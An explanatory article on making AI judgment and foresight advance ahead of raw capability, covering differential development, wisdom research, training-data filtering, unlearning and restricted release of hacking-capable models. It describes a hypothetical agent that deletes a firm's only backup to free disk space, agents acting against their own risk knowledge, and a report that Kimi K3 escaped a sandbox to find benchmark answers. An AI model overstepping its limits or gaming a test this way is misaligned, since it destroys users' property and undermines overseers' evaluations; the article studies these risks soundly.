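# Advancing AI judgment and foresight ahead of raw capability

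## What judgment, foresight and raw capability mean

Advancing judgment ahead of raw capability is an AI safety proposal about the order in which AI systems gain their abilities. Its supporters want AI to become good at forecasting, weighing consequences and holding back before it becomes much better at getting things done. Some of them would also withhold destructive skills, such as hacking, until judgment has caught up. They hope to prevent unintended catastrophes, in which an AI system does great damage during an ordinary task because it gave that damage little weight when choosing its actions.

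### Agents and recklessness

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using accounts, over many steps towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and software that carries out the actions the model proposes. The software returns each result to the model, which then proposes the next action, until the task is finished. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In one common form, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a test suite or comparing the output with a known answer.

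Suppose a small company's server has run out of disk space and an employee tells an agent to free 200 gigabytes. The agent reports success after deleting a large folder that no program had opened for months and that held the only backup of the company's customer records.

The agent did well on raw capability, the ability to complete tasks whatever their side effects, because it freed up disk space. But it was also a reckless agent, meaning one that causes harm by ignoring or discounting side effects while pursuing its task, without seeking power. Recklessness is therefore different from a better-known worry in AI safety, that systems will gather resources or resist shutdown because doing so serves their goals. The agent in the example did not seek influence over anyone. How much harm a reckless agent can do depends heavily on its skills and access. An agent with permission to delete files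 can lose one firm's data. If it has a destructive skill, a narrow ability that can cause large harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, the same carelessness could affect other people's machines.

### The three parts of judgment

For an agent, judgment means predicting the effects of an action, giving the predicted harms their proper weight, and acting on the result by going ahead, stopping, asking or choosing another way. The first step is foresight, which means accurately predicting what will happen, including the effects of a given action.

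Decision theory puts the first two parts into one line. For an action *a* and each possible outcome *o*, prediction supplies a probability P(*o* | *a*) and weighing supplies a value V(*o*). The expected value of the action is the sum over all outcomes:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

The third part is whatever makes the agent act on this sum. Some invented numbers show how each part can fail while the others work. Suppose the freed space is worth 1 unit to the company, losing records it turns out to need costs 1,000, and the true chance that deletion causes such a loss is 2 per cent. The expected loss is then 20 units, against a gain of 1, so the agent should leave the folder alone or take a few seconds to ask the employee about it.

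If foresight fails, the agent mistakes the folder for leftover temporary files or assumes a second copy exists, and puts the chance of loss at 0.01 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.1 units, so deletion looks sensible even though the agent's values and restraint are sound.

If weighing fails, the agent correctly estimates the chance of loss at 2 per cent but values the customer records at 10 units instead of 1,000, because the instruction mentioned only disk space. It calculates an expected loss of 0.2 units and deletes the folder. Better forecasting would not prevent this mistake. Even if the true chance of loss were 9 per cent and the agent estimated it perfectly, it would calculate an expected loss of 0.9 units, still below the gain.

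If acting fails, the agent gets everything right up to the last step. It may even write in its working notes that the folder looks like the only backup, and then issue the delete command. This can happen because a language model generates its reasoning as text and then its action as more text, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning will determine the action.

Judgment in this sense is different from caution. An agent that stops to ask about every empty temporary file also has poor judgment, because it gives too much weight to trivial risks. People will soon switch it off or stop reading its questions.

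Foresight requires some representation of how a situation changes after an action. An internal or separate model that predicts these changes is usually called a world model, though researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they have applied it to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and that some would say any policy for choosing actions implicitly contains a world model. The paper also notes that a world model only needs to capture the properties of reality relevant to its purpose. This matters for the backup because a model of a file system could predict free space to the byte but contain no information about which files the company can replace.

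Researchers have begun to measure the parts of judgment separately. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested whether language-model agents knew in the abstract that a kind of action was risky, whether they could spot the risk in a record of actual steps, and whether they avoided it when placed in the same situation. Pass rates were above 98.4 per cent for knowing about the risk, averaged 78.2 per cent for spotting it and fell to 13.3 per cent for avoiding it. The first two tests relate to foresight. The third combines weighing the risk with acting on that assessment, since an agent that goes ahead may have discounted the harm or may have failed to follow its own assessment, and the pass rate cannot distinguish the two.

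*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) isolates the last step more cleanly, and uses the phrase "knowing-doing gap" for models that have the relevant knowledge but do not act on it. The experimenters gave the model a rule for weighing its options. It had to score each one by a formula that combines the average reward so far with a bonus for options it had seldom tried, and then act on the scores. They measured knowing by comparing the model's scores with the true ones, and doing by checking whether it picked the top-scoring option. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Utrecht, York and University College London went further, estimating beliefs, action values and action preferences separately as agents moved through simple grid worlds described in text. They concluded that some failures arise in translating information into action rather than from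 missing information, though they add that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

### Narrower and broader meanings

Economists use "judgment" for the middle part alone. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) follows decision theory in defining prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgment as assigning values to consequences. It uses this distinction to explain why AI tools help different workers in different jobs. In a call centre, where workers differed mainly in prediction, an AI assistant raised productivity by 34 per cent among novices and barely at all among experienced workers. In a university debating competition, where judgment mattered more, generative AI made the stronger debaters 12 per cent more likely to win and changed little for the weaker ones. In both settings, a person decides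 what to do with the AI's output. An agent working alone has to value the consequences itself or rely on instructions and limits that people set beforehand.

Psychologists who study wisdom include much more than these three parts. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares seven psychological accounts of wisdom, whose elements include concern for the common good, regulation of one's emotions, perspective-taking and awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. The paper's own account treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. Some of these problems are "radically uncertain", which means that nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities without being arbitrary. Others involve conflicting values that have no common scale. The expected-value formula fails in both cases, because the first kind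 of problem provides no usable P and the second no usable V. The three-part split is therefore a simplification, and it suits the deleted backups better than a family quarrel over money, which is one of the paper's examples.

### Differential development before 2025

The proposal to change the order in which AI systems gain abilities comes from an older proposal to change the order in which whole technologies arrive. *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, starts from the weakness of bans. Bostrom reasoned that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but "even a single breach could be terminal" when the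 technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment.

Bostrom argues that people can influence how fast technologies develop and possibly the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, a policy of slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against hostile nanotechnology should be in place before many powers can attack with it. Work that advances offence and defence equally is, with some exceptions, neutral for security. The same passage includes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early. Bostrom acknowledged its dangers but thought that humanity would have to face them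 eventually, and that a superintelligence could meanwhile advise on policy and shorten the wait for defences against nanotechnology.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later tested the premise about bans against history. He found that bans can work where a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single body decides. They tend to fail where small groups can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives are strong, and where many parties have a say. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because algorithms and code spread so easily. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. The order in which technologies arrive can still matter a great deal, even if they all arrive eventually. Sandberg sees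 no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that developing vaccines first would have prevented the massive pandemics of the New World.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in 2012, under the name *differential intellectual progress*. This put the protective and the dangerous work in the same field. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser restated the idea as a call for progress on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. He described the two kinds of research as being in a race, with capabilities research ahead and widening its lead. The plan included little about making the public or governments wiser.

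Brian Tomasik made that extension in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that adds philosophical reflection, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation to the list of things to advance. He argued that a slower and more clear-headed world gives every set of values a better chance, since people racing to build AI leave out whatever does not help them win. Reflection in only some places could backfire, because if the fastest developers keep their pace while everyone else stops to think, those who stopped are less likely to shape the outcome.

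According to Tomasik, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested using forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and similar tools to improve the forecasts and decisions of major institutions, so that they respond better to developments such as AI. Tomasik cautions that these tools would also indirectly speed up technology, and might accelerate arms races if militaries used them.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research. Their model was climate policy, where governments advance low-emission technologies ahead of the alternatives. Efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, and the team proposed looking across a portfolio for technologies that reduce the risks of others. They wrote that this requires being able to anticipate a technology's effects and change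 its timing, and found both "sometimes viable". Sandbrink and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2024 with the same substance under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

Their most useful addition is probably a set of four categories, summarised in their forum post *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, defensive technologies reduce the risk without changing the risky technology, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less danger. In AI, an agent skilled at hacking is a risk-increasing technology. Training that improves the agent's judgment is a safety technology, a program that repairs software flaws before anyone can exploit them is a defensive one, and a limited tool that does the same job as the agent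 without freedom to act is a substitute.

Other writers focused on the defensive category. *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists among its predecessors Vitalik Buterin's "def/acc", a programme for accelerating defensive technologies, and an essay by Michael Nielsen on problems with the differential framing.

### Two proposals and what divides people about them

Differential development of AI agents' abilities could take two forms. One is to put more research, data and computing power into forecasting, weighing and restraint, so that judgment improves faster than raw capability. The research organisation Forethought has proposed a version of this. The other is to gate destructive skills, which means withholding a skill, a model or access to it until a stated condition is met, in this case a demonstration that judgment is good enough. A developer could adopt either approach without the other.

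Judgment and foresight are harder to separate from raw capability than the technologies in Bostrom's cases are from each other. A laboratory can work on a vaccine without improving the pathogen, but an agent's judgment and its skills usually sit in the same model and draw on much the same knowledge. People therefore disagree about spillover, the amount by which work on judgment also speeds up raw capability. If spillover is large, a programme to advance judgment would mostly advance AI in general. People also disagree about whether practice at forecasting elections or prices makes an agent better at predicting what a delete command will do.

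People also disagree about which part of judgment fails when agents do harm. Some blame foresight and expect better prediction to prevent much of the harm, perhaps through lookahead, in which a system simulates the results of candidate actions before choosing one. Others think agents often foresee the harm and proceed anyway, so they expect better prediction to change little unless agents also get better at weighing consequences and showing restraint.

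Safety improvements may also lead to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Similarly, people who trust an agent's forecasts might give it wider permissions and check its work less, and an agent with better forecasts might attempt actions it would otherwise have avoided. People disagree about whether this would cancel all of the safety gain or only part of it.

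It is still unclear who would pay for an agent's good judgment. A customer can see at once that the agent has freed the disk space, but it is much harder to notice that it left the backup alone.

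## The case for building foresight and wisdom first

Proponents expect AI to keep gaining capability whatever they do, but they think they can influence which abilities arrive first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) make the fullest version of this case in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for Forethought. They want to speed up tools that help people see what is coming and reach agreements, and tools for addressing specific dangers, such as AI that automates safety research or screens for pandemic pathogens.

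### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. They think efforts to speed up an application may gain only weeks or months in fashionable or obviously profitable areas, and perhaps a year or more elsewhere. They argue that even a small gain could matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly, because a few months may then separate a weak system from a much stronger one. A small speed-up could also mean that a protective ability arrives before the dangerous ability it is meant to counter.

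Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose agents gain a destructive skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks, in month 12. They gain the judgment to match it in month 20. In each month between, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a reckless agent causes a catastrophe, and the chance drops to zero once the judgment arrives. For a gap of *g* months, the total risk is:

Risk = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*g*

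With a gap of eight months, that comes to about 3.9 per cent. The table shows what happens if extra work brings judgment forward by five months, with different amounts of spillover to the destructive skill.

| Effect of the extra work | Skill arrives (month) | Judgment arrives (month) | Gap (months) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 12 | 20 | 8 | 3.9% |
| Judgment five months earlier | 12 | 15 | 3 | 1.5% |
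| Judgment five months earlier, skill two months earlier | 10 | 15 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Judgment five months earlier, skill five months earlier | 7 | 15 | 8 | 3.9% |

Only the difference between the two speed-ups affects the total. Five months of spillover cancels the gain and also starts the dangerous period five months sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. With more spillover, the work does net harm.

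In this example, the skill still arrives first in every row. Reversing the order would take a net gain of more than eight months, so a small push can reverse it only when the two abilities would have arrived close together. Even without reversing the order, a push is useful because each month it takes off the gap lowers the risk by nearly half a percentage point.

The example optimistically assumes that good judgment removes the risk completely. If it only halved the monthly risk, getting it five months earlier would reduce the total risk by only about half as much. The example also assumes that agents have the new judgment as soon as it exists. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out in a footnote that a protective ability has to come early enough for people to build the systems that depend on it. If developers took three months to put better judgment into the agents people use, the original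 gap would grow to eleven months and the risk to about 5.4 per cent. Cutting that delay by a month would reduce the risk as much as finishing the research a month sooner, and it would probably cause less spillover because the ability already exists.

### Four ways to speed things up

The first of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's four levers is data and evaluation. They suggest, for example, collecting records of identified mistakes to train systems that help people avoid big errors. For agents, the equivalent might be a set of tasks in which an agent destroyed something irreplaceable, with a label on the step where it should have asked. Good performance measures also speed up progress, partly because developers can train systems against an automatic score and compete for the best results. Training towards one measure may also improve other abilities, so the ideal measure for this purpose has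 little of this spillover. They add that a net gain is still possible with some spillover, as in the third row of the table.

The second lever is scaffolding, the software around a model that gets more out of it without retraining. Simple scaffolding for the disk-space agent would make it list, before each deletion, what the company would lose. The next generation of models may make such work obsolete, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it could still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period.

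The third lever is computing power. As AI systems take over more of AI research, changing research priorities will largely mean deciding how to use computing power. A fairly small number of people in companies and governments will make those decisions, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to win their support early. The last lever is adoption, which includes better interfaces, trusted brands and institutions ready to use the tools once they work.

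They leave out learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architecture, because improvements to these are usually too general to favour one application over another.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) prefers these measures to slowing dangerous work down, mainly because a group can use them without anyone's permission. It argues, much as Bostrom did about bans, that one successful developer is enough for a breakthrough, while a delay needs nearly everyone to hold back. Slowing things down also puts its supporters in conflict with people who value the technology, often for good reasons, whereas almost nobody objects to better forecasts. The paper still supports some efforts to slow dangerous developments, though it considers them less promising and less neglected.

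This is a good reason for a small organisation to work on foresight, but it doesn't show that foresight will be developed first. A company that wants a better hacking agent doesn't need anyone's permission either, and it may have far more money.

Efforts so far are modest. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had suggested that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working to reduce existential risks should already be focusing on helpful AI applications.

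### Whether understanding can outpace the power to act

Andreas Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, which makes AI tools for finding and interpreting scientific research. In an October 2025 talk, published by Elicit as *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, he asked how our ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than our ability to get things done in it, or to disrupt and destroy it. He thinks superintelligence may arrive only six to twelve months after AI begins to greatly speed up AI research. Tools for better reasoning would have to be well on their way into use before then.

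Stuhlmüller divides the work into "raising the floor", which means improving reasoning across society, and "raising the ceiling", which means going beyond what the best human thinkers can do. Automatic notes that add missing context to social media posts would raise the floor. So would public tests of whether chatbots flatter their users, or of whether the things they call 70 per cent likely happen seven times in ten. A system that searched an enormous tree of possible futures, as game-playing programs search possible moves, would raise the ceiling. He doesn't know whether all this will happen fast enough, and suspects that getting people to use the tools may matter more than building them.

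Building foresight first is possible only if people can speed up understanding separately from the power to act. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden gives some reasons to think they can. He compares "understanding", such as forecasting, policy analysis and philosophy, with "building", such as coding and biological research. Builders usually find out sooner whether something works, and they can more often describe their problem in precise mathematics. Their work also divides more easily into specialised parts, while someone trying to understand a political crisis has to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Finnveden admits there are exceptions, but thinks the differences are large enough that some methods will help one side more than the other. He suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for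 understanding to get ahead.

Predicting an agent's side effects involves both kinds of question. Whether a command will delete a folder is a technical question with a quick and definite answer, but whether the company will need that folder next March depends on its habits, contracts and what its employees forgot to write down. Finnveden's argument gives more reason to expect separate progress on the second question than on the first.

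He also offers criteria for choosing projects, because he expects much of the work in this area to be useless within a couple of years. The first is based on the "bitter lesson" that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. This favors a system that generates millions of practice questions about the future and later marks the answers over a handwritten list of folders an agent must never touch. He would also avoid anything companies already have strong incentives to build, such as agents that can work for longer. Even a short-lived project may be worthwhile if it shows AI companies and governments what good AI advice could do, since they will control the most powerful systems and he wants them to invest early.

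Chris Leong goes further in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, a prize-winning competition essay. He proposes aiming for a "wisdom explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. The wisdom explosion would take place in a system of people and AI working together, preferably across several organisations. Each gain in wisdom would make the next one easier because wiser people are better, for instance, at telling good advice from bad and noticing which of their assumptions need questioning.

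Leong expects work on AI wisdom to have less spillover than ordinary AI research, because the wisest people are not always the cleverest and fairly weak models might therefore be enough. He also thinks reckless developers would be at a disadvantage. They are less likely to want wisdom, and because people are part of the system, foolish operators would get poor results. If reckless developers succeeded anyway, they might become wise enough to see their mistake.

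These guesses are interesting but have little evidence behind them. Leong calls the definition vague and accepts that the whole concept may be incoherent. He also notes that o1, an OpenAI model that gains ability by reasoning longer before answering, makes it less likely that wisdom could take off at a lower level of capability than intelligence. Such models have since become common, which strengthens this doubt.

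In a January 2026 note for Forethought, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, William MacAskill proposes building "artificial wisdom" while limiting dangerous abilities. He uses the term for abilities such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding mutually beneficial agreements. He would like AI to become superhuman at these before it becomes more generally capable, as it did at chess and Go, and he wants governments to encourage this with subsidies and prizes. A country could even gain from a rival having some of these abilities, because a system that finds good treaties helps both parties. One difficulty he raises is that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to give it a prohibited skill. MacAskill describes the note as unfinished and says he does not plan to continue it.

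### Wisdom as a set of strategies

None of these writers explains in detail what a wise AI system would do differently. Johnson and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, come closest. Their opinion article on wise machines, published in its final version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, offers arguments and proposals but no new experiments. In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, Johnson summarized the argument by saying that nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, even if that toddler were the smartest person in the world.

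The article divides the strategies that make up wisdom into two levels. An object-level strategy, such as a rule of thumb, a story about how events will unfold or a formal calculation, produces a possible answer to what the article calls an intractable problem, one that calculation can't settle. People have many of these strategies, and they often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. They include intellectual humility (awareness of what one does and doesn't know) and a willingness to look for other points of view. In one of the article's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

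Metacognition regulates the object-level strategies through three processes. Suppose the disk-space agent from the earlier example has two rules of thumb, to delete files nobody has opened for months and never to delete the only copy of anything. *Seeking inputs* means finding the information a strategy needs, so the agent looks for a second copy of the customer records. *Resolving conflicts* means choosing between strategies that recommend different things, so the agent has to recognize that the rule about only copies matters more than the rule about old files. *Monitoring outcomes* means checking that a strategy's result makes sense. A plan that frees disk space by destroying the company's customer records should fail this check, even if every step towards it looked reasonable.

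For safety, Johnson and colleagues suggest that an agent might lean towards inaction whenever an action risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. Taken literally, this rule would stop an agent from doing almost anything, since most actions violate someone's norms. They therefore say that the agent needs metacognition to regulate the rule, which includes trying to learn what the conflicting views are. They would rather give AI systems good strategies than the "right" values, partly because people disagree about values and partly because today's values may be mistaken.

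They doubt that ordinary training will produce wise metacognition, because it usually rewards a model's output, and a model can produce a wise-looking answer for bad reasons. One solution would be to teach the model first to choose the right strategy, such as recognising when to be humble, and then to carry it out. Another would be to ask for both a strategy and an answer, and to reward the model only when the combination is right. The second method might teach models to describe wise strategies without following them. The article itself helps to explain why, since models often give accounts of their reasoning that do not match how they reached their answers.

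If training is not enough, developers may have to change how the systems work. The article suggests checkpoints at which a model pauses to reconsider, or seeks outside verification, whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This would help an agent that is unsure about the backup folder, but an agent that confidently mistakes the folder for temporary files would not trigger the checkpoint.

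To test for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would start with the dilemmas psychologists use to study wise reasoning in people. Researchers would write new versions, since the old ones may be in the models' training data, and experts would score the model's reflections against fixed criteria. Some dilemmas should be ones agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. This would measure what a model writes about a dilemma, which can be very different from what it does, as in the risk tests described earlier. Johnson and colleagues accept that no advance test can replace real-world experience, and say AI should therefore be deployed slowly.

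Some of the article's claims about AI are out of date. It says that AI "will not act autonomously" in the medium term and will remain a collaborative tool, which the authors offered partly as reassurance in case wise AI turned out badly. But agents were already searching the web, running code and editing files by themselves when the article appeared. Its claim that language models lack explicit planning is also hard to apply to agents that write a plan, carry out a step and revise the plan after seeing the result.

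The article also says that models invent explanations for their answers instead of examining how they reached them, which is now too sweeping. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-monitoring in language models, describes an experiment in which GPT-5, but not the older GPT-4o, could explain how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision roughly as well as people can.

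Other weaknesses have lasted longer. Liu and colleagues report that overconfidence is widespread, and that models often have useful information about how likely they are to fail but do not act on it. They also report that rewarding models for assessing their own performance accurately made them better at expressing how uncertain they were. This suggests that targeted training can improve at least one part of wisdom.

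The argument for working on wisdom directly is stronger if wisdom does not come automatically with capability. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in agents in *Accurate but Not Humble*. They gave the agents questions with two passages that contradicted each other, and longer research tasks on which the underlying model was confident of a wrong answer. They then checked the record of each run for whether the agent noticed the conflict, took a further step to settle it and, when its final answer was wrong, told the user about any remaining uncertainty.

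More accurate agents were not necessarily humbler. Some noticed a conflict but then gave a wrong answer with no warning. The contradictory passages also greatly reduced accuracy. An agent running on GPT-5 got 3.2 per cent of these questions right, compared with 58.4 per cent of matching questions without a conflict. When Sun and colleagues added instructions to be humble, agents often admitted uncertainty more but got fewer answers right. Instructions are a crude method, and the models are no longer the newest. Still, the result suggests that making agents humbler need not make them much more capable, and that developers may have to give up some performance to do it.

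Better reasoning does not automatically make AI more cooperative either. Johnson and colleagues hope that wise AI would be cooperative, because wise people tend to care more about the common good. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of language models in public goods games, where each player gains by keeping their money but the group does best if everybody contributes. Reasoning models cooperated less, and models that failed to cooperate tended to reason about how to maximise their own gain. The models are old now, but the finding is a reason not to treat longer reasoning as a substitute for wisdom.

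Johnson and colleagues say that building wise AI would be riskier than halting all AI progress. They still favour building it because they expect developers to keep advancing capabilities rapidly regardless.

### Wiser people and wiser agents

These writers propose two different things. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Stuhlmüller, Finnveden and MacAskill mostly want tools that make people wiser. Johnson and colleagues want better judgment in the AI system itself, and Leong's combined system would need some of each. The difference is important for reckless agents, because an agent often does its damage before anyone knows there was a decision to make.

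Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* gives examples of tools for people. One would answer questions about the future as accurately as a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another would produce scenarios showing where different decisions might lead. The small company would probably still have lost its customer records if it had owned both tools. The employee asked for 200 gigabytes of space and had no reason to request a forecast about a particular folder, because the agent chose the folder later, on its own. A long task may involve hundreds of choices like that.

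Tools for people could still help by slower routes. Before installing an agent, a company's managers might learn that it has a 10 per cent chance of destroying something important within a year, and decide to keep the backups out of its reach. An AI developer might delay a model with strong hacking skills after seeing a similar forecast. Finnveden puts most of his hope in such decisions. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who do not want one but underestimate the danger, and says his estimate of the risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it. His reasoning applies to reckless agents too, since nobody wants an accidental catastrophe. But people would have to act on what they learn, even when a competitor is about to release a similar product.

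A reader with experience of scenario planning replied to Forethought that much of the exercise's value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If software does this thinking for them, they may get worse at imagining possibilities and consider only the options it presents.

Tools can also affect agents more directly. AI that automates safety research might help researchers find better ways to train judgment. A developer could connect a forecasting tool to an agent and require the agent to consult it before any irreversible action. The tool would supply foresight, but the agent would still have to weigh the predicted harm properly and act accordingly.

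Training judgment into the agent is the most direct approach, but Forethought's argument supports it less well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concentrate on applications built on top of general AI systems. They separately discuss changing how AI itself is built, which they call "differential paradigm development". Their example is favouring agents made from a language model and visible scaffolding over agents trained as a single whole, because people can see more of what the scaffolded agents are doing. They warn that promoting a paradigm may speed up AI in general more than promoting an application would. Training judgment into a general-purpose agent falls somewhere between the two, and unlike building a forecasting website, it changes the same model that the agent's skills depend on. It would do the most to reduce recklessness in agents, but it would probably also speed up general AI progress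 the most.

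## The case for withholding destructive skills until judgment matches

Better judgment may arrive late however much people spend on it. Gating narrows the gap by delaying the destructive skill instead. In the earlier example, the hacking skill arrived in month 12 and matching judgment in month 20, for a total risk of about 3.9 per cent. If every developer withheld the hacking skill until month 20, the risk would fall to zero, even with judgment arriving no sooner. If one rival released the skill in month 15, and its agents became just as widespread, the dangerous period would last five months and the risk would be about 2.5 per cent.

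Gating also limits the damage if nobody works out how to train judgment, because reckless agents will lack the hacking skill. And it would give developers a commercial reason to improve their agents' judgment, because they couldn't sell a hacking agent until its judgment was good enough.

Developers already withhold skills and models for various reasons. They can do so at several stages, from choosing training data to deciding whether to release a model.

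### Leaving material out of training

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A developer can remove dangerous documents from that collection before training starts.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested withholding knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They filtered the training data in several stages and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

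When used for agents, this method has a serious weakness. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An agent with web access can therefore look up and use much of what its developer left out.

Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program. The best evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot announced in October 2026. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and retrain it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security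 tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removed material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. The version trained on everything solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

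Removing the data reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by 9.5 percentage points, a sixth of the roughly 57 it would otherwise have gained. That is a small reduction for a method that targets the source of the skill. The model apparently lost little useful ability too, since the released version scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. The exact loss is unknown, however, because the published comparison doesn't include a general coding score for the version trained on everything. The removed skill would probably not be hard to restore, since security material is easy to find and a model that already solves four-fifths of the tasks has little left to relearn.

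Moonshot based its release condition on hacking ability rather than judgment. Maier reports that the company did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it considered K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule would allow the release of a reckless model as soon as a careful one with the same hacking score. Moonshot had reason to consider the difference, because in August Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online.

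### Removing a skill after training

Developers often discover a dangerous skill only once a model is finished. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that skill. Typically, training on examples of the skill pushes the model towards wrong or useless answers, or scrambles the internal signals it uses to reach right ones. The developer also trains the model on a second set of examples to preserve its other behaviour.

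Unlearning takes much less compute than training again from scratch, but the second set of examples has to cover everything worth keeping. If it includes too few examples of repairing memory errors, the model may lose that ability along with the ability to exploit them. Unlearning also tends to suppress knowledge rather than erase it, so a modest amount of retraining can bring the skill back. O'Brien and colleagues found that safeguards developers added to a finished model failed far sooner than filtering did.

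This is close to disqualifying for an open-weight model. A developer that keeps its weights private faces less risk, because outsiders can't freely retrain the model. The developer could also keep the original version and deploy it once judgment was good enough.

Unlike withholding a skill, training a model to refuse requests for attacks leaves the skill in place. Refusal training also addresses a different danger, which is malicious requests. A reckless agent might exploit a flaw in a neighbouring system without being asked to, because that is the quickest way to finish an innocent task. A safeguard that looks for malicious requests would miss this, because the request was harmless.

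### Restricting access

A developer can also leave the skill in the model and limit who uses it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

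The partners kept access to the model's full skill, while everyone else had no access to the model and so missed its gains in ordinary programming and research. Anthropic could lift the restriction at any time, but outsiders would find it fairly hard to undo because they would have to steal the weights or build an equal model.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking ability, which could speed up attacks if the model were widely available. Judgment can't have been the deciding condition, because the company considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures". An aligned model behaves as its developers intend, which includes much of what judgment means for an agent. Mythos Preview would have qualified for general release if the only requirement had been to behave better than the previous model.

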